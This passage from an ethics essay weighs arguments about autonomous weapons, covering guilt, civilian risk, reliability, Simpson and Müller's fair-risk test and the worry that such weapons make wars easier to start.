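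Riesen's argument about guilt is unusual. He compares a commander who wrongly approves a strike alone with a panel of eleven people who make the same mistake together. He thinks the panel is better because guilt, like pain, gets disproportionately worse the more concentrated it is. For example, if its badness rose with the square of each person's share, one person with eleven units of guilt would suffer 11² = 121 units of badness, while eleven people with one unit each would suffer 11 in total. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread guilt, moving it from young soldiers to designers, testers and officials.

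One worry is that guilt also makes people careful. Riesen answers that spreading responsibility might make a drone pilot careless but can't affect a machine. But spreading responsibility can still affect the people who test the machine and the commander who releases it. An engineer who expects to bear a thousandth of the blame for a family's death may be less willing to delay delivery for one more test.

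Riesen also argues that robots could save lives on the other side. He says armies should use non-lethal means when this doesn't put their soldiers at unnecessary risk, and robots make this possible more often. He cites John Canning's hope for a machine that would attack weapons and leave the people holding them alive. A farmer who keeps a rifle for protection would lose only the rifle to such a machine, whereas a nervous soldier might kill him. Riesen concedes that the argument applies equally to remote-controlled machines.

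### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows

Human targeting could be much better. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. One of the ten was an aid worker who, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, had been loading water jugs into his car. Even Renic and Schwarz (2023), who oppose autonomous weapons, cite research by Larry Lewis in *Crimes of Dispassion* which found that human misidentification accounted for nearly half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan.

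Software might help protect civilians. The Belfer Center describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. But the same systems could warn a human operator, so their success wouldn't show that the operator was unnecessary.

AI models did poorly in the most direct recent test. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the American company Vals AI asked 14 models to mark military targets in pictures of a battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The researchers generated most of the pictures and took the rest from real drone footage. The models sometimes marked civilians, medical workers, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets.

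That is a good reason not to connect a general-purpose model to a missile. It isn't evidence of how well purpose-built targeting software performs, or of how many of the same mistakes soldiers would make with the same pictures. The report's figures of 71% for one model and 6% for another are the shares of answers in which the model marked any target, rightly or wrongly, so a low figure may only mean that the model usually declined to help.

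Anthropic (2026) found that AI models could do some military and intelligence tasks that once required scarce experts, in tests that included locating people from fragments of information, but locating a person doesn't establish that an army may attack them. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* advertises the detection of Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, which is a measure of speed. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, describes one real attack, which isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

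Even a low error rate would need careful interpretation, because the share of civilians among the people targeted depends on who is present. In a market with 1,000 civilians and ten fighters, software that classifies people correctly 99 times in a hundred would label about ten fighters and ten civilians as targets, so about half the people it picked out would be innocent. In a trench with a hundred soldiers and no civilians, the same software would pick out no civilians.

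A model's test scores may not predict how it will perform in war. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that a model with acceptable scores may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its outputs under pressure, and recommends evaluating the model, its data, its operators and the command structure together. The Brennan Center says that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. On this evidence, nobody can say whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, except perhaps where there are hardly any civilians.

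### Reliability depends on the user

Asking how reliable a weapon is in general may be a mistake anyway. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task, place and user. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, where a trained marine who keeps clearing out the sand will get better results than a novice.

The article applies this to missiles that home in on radio emissions. If one hits a civilian transmitter, it has worked as anyone who knew the missile would have expected, and the fault lies with whoever fired it there. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon briefly confined to an enemy trench might be acceptable, because its users know what is in the trench.

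This is right, and it makes claims like Arkin's harder to assess, because there is no general answer to whether robots will be safer than soldiers. Manufacturers could also use it as an excuse, by calling any accident misuse. If most armies that buy a weapon will predictably use it in towns, whoever decides whether to allow its sale should count the deaths in towns.

### Simpson and Müller's test

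Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons by asking whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. They don't simply add up the deaths and choose the smaller total, as Arkin's argument may suggest we should, and they reject Sparrow's view that someone must be responsible for each death.

They compare autonomous weapons to ordinary engineered products. A bridge has a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that its builders ought to achieve, such as standing for a hundred years and carrying lorries of up to five tonnes. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because making every bridge strong enough for such a flood would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. For some products, a single failure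 doesn't show that anything is wrong. If an anti-malaria drug makes one patient hallucinate, we need to know how many others have taken it safely. Autonomous weapons could have a tolerance level too, and some of the civilian deaths they caused would then be nobody's fault, although someone might still owe compensation.

The hard part is deciding what level of risk is fair to people who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller use the example of a population of 20 million, in which each person faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. The philosopher James Lenman devised policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

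| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that the others can be safer, and those million could reasonably object. Nobody could object to G on those grounds, because everybody's risk falls, although by more for some than for others. H would be fairer than G if it were available.

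Replacing soldiers can't work like H, because it removes the soldiers' risk entirely and leaves the civilians with some. But it can work like G if the civilians' risk also falls. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The risk to the other side's civilians must be lower than it would be if only humans fought, and as low as the technology allows. They compare the weapon to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they are better off if the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

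### Seven deaths or five

The following figures are invented to show how the test differs from a simple count, and they leave out enemy fighters. An army has to clear a district where 10,000 civilians live.

| Who clears the district | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Robots | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Improved robots | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If only the number of deaths matters, the army should send the robots, because two fewer people would die. Under Simpson and Müller's test, it must not, because each civilian's risk would rise from 4 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. As in policy F, but on a smaller scale, the army would be making its soldiers safer in exchange for a civilian's life.

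I don't think the simple count justifies the first robots, even though the three soldiers are people too and may be conscripts who never wanted to be there. The army would itself be killing an extra civilian, who gets nothing in return. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that some writers think an army may put its own soldiers' safety ahead of the other side's civilians. The first robots might be permissible on that view, but Simpson and Müller's own test is stricter.

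The improved robots pass if nobody could feasibly have made them safer. They would fail if, for example, a better sensor could feasibly have reduced the deaths from three to two. However, the first condition is a little too strict. Robots that killed exactly four civilians would fail it, even though they would save three soldiers and leave no civilian worse off.

The average risk to civilians can also fall while the risk to some of them rises. Suppose the three people killed by the improved robots are all bus passengers, because the software mistakes buses for troop carriers, and soldiers would have killed only one bus passenger. Civilians as a whole are safer, but bus passengers are three times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller treat the civilians as one group, but they objected to policy F because it sacrificed some people to protect others, so they should apply the test to bus passengers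 separately.

The table also leaves out remote control. If remote operators do as well as soldiers on the ground, they will kill four civilians and lose nobody, and that total of four is better than the first robots' result on either method. Saving the three soldiers is therefore a reason to keep soldiers out of the district, but not an additional reason to let a machine choose the targets. Simpson and Müller made this point themselves in a policy memo, *Killer Robots: Regulate, Don't Ban* (2014). Because remote control already spares soldiers, they would permit autonomous killing only for a compelling military reason. They give three: the fight is too fast for people, there are too many machines for people to control, or the link to the operator may fail. If the enemy is jamming every signal in the district, the army cannot use remote control and must again choose between soldiers and autonomous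 robots.

### Killing without passion

Arkin treats emotion as a major cause of atrocities. Renic and Schwarz reply that people have committed some of the worst ones coldly. In the Boer War, British forces under Lord Kitchener cleared civilians from the countryside and kept a weekly tally of the guerrillas they had killed, wounded or captured. In Vietnam, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and American troops came to treat almost anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons share some of the features that made such killing easy, though they don't claim that the weapons are morally equivalent to these campaigns or to the Nazi genocide, which they also discuss.

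Renic and Schwarz take three of these features from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. *Authorization* means that someone in charge has approved the killing, so those who carry it out stop asking whether it is right. Software that seems cleverer than its operators can have the same effect. *Routinization* breaks the work into small steps, none of which seems like the moment for doubt. *Dehumanization* reduces the victims to less than people, such as objects that match a profile. Renic and Schwarz add that soldiers often fail to show restraint, but a machine lacks even the capacity for it.

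An obvious reply is that human beings carried out all of these campaigns. Thousands of men with ordinary consciences burned farms and counted bodies, so the campaigns are hardly evidence that putting a person at the trigger prevents cold killing. A civilian whose town is about to be attacked might also care more about how often each kind of army kills civilians than about what its fighters can feel.

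But Renic and Schwarz do expose a gap in Arkin's comparison. Robots might prevent murders that angry soldiers commit against orders, but a government could leave out the ethical governor, and its robots would then carry out any murders it ordered. This could be a good exchange for an army that wants to obey the law, but it would be terrible for people living under a government that wants to kill them, and such governments can also buy robots.

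### Recklessness and recall

Leveringhaus, who thinks it reckless to use unpredictable weapons in most of the places where states fight, suggests that accuracy can also encourage recklessness, because armies that trust precision weapons fire them into crowded cities where they would once have held back. If a new weapon kills half as many civilians per strike but the army launches three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Simpson and Müller's test can account for this because it covers the risk from an army's operations as a whole, so a manufacturer can't show that a weapon passes by reporting only errors per strike.

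Defenders reply that engineers will make the weapons more predictable, and that soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus says the engineers must prove the first claim. He answers the second by saying that robots can't replace soldiers in every task, so human errors and crimes will continue alongside the machines' mistakes. In 2022 he also doubted that machines would do any better than people, and pointed out that a fully armed system can do far more damage than one soldier. His doubt about performance could become outdated. The point about damage will get stronger if armies buy thousands of copies of the same software, because all the copies could make the same mistake at once, which is unlikely with thousands of soldiers.

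He also worries about what happens after a war. If an autonomous submarine is hunting ships somewhere in the ocean when the two sides sign a peace treaty, it may be hard to tell it to stop. Such weapons might go on killing for years, as landmines do, and they would be much better able to fight than landmines are.

This is serious for a submarine that can stay at sea for months, but not for a drone whose battery lasts forty minutes. Engineers could also design the submarine to disarm itself unless it received a fresh authorisation every week. The navy would then lose the use of it whenever the enemy blocked its signals, which is one of the situations autonomous weapons are meant for. A navy that will not accept this limit should not deploy the submarine.

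### Easier wars

Amoroso and Tamburrini, like Lin, worry that sparing soldiers makes war easier to start. Riesen notes that they fear more military operations without democratic control. If wars became more frequent, replacing soldiers could reduce deaths in each war and still increase deaths overall. If robots reduced civilian deaths per war by a quarter, a one-third increase in the number of similar wars would cancel the gain, since ¾ × 4/3 = 1.

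Riesen replies that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be worse in this respect than piloted drones or anything else that makes fighting safer. Leveringhaus adds that we can't tell whether a weapon causes wars without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Nobody knows whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought each other if they had not had nuclear weapons. More wars would not necessarily be worse if the additional ones were just, such as an intervention to stop a massacre that no country would risk its own troops to prevent. He is more concerned about small, secret attacks, for which a stealthy weapon that needs no radio link would be ideal.

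Simpson and Müller call the worry serious and say that passing their test does not by itself make a weapon permissible. They also mention a difficulty that Riesen's comparison with piloted drones does not account for. Some philosophers hope that soldiers will refuse to fight in unjust wars. A government that wants to fight one with Reapers still needs hundreds of pilots and sensor operators who are willing to kill for it, and some of them may resign or talk to a journalist. With autonomous weapons, it would still need technicians and commanders, but far fewer people would have to agree to each killing.
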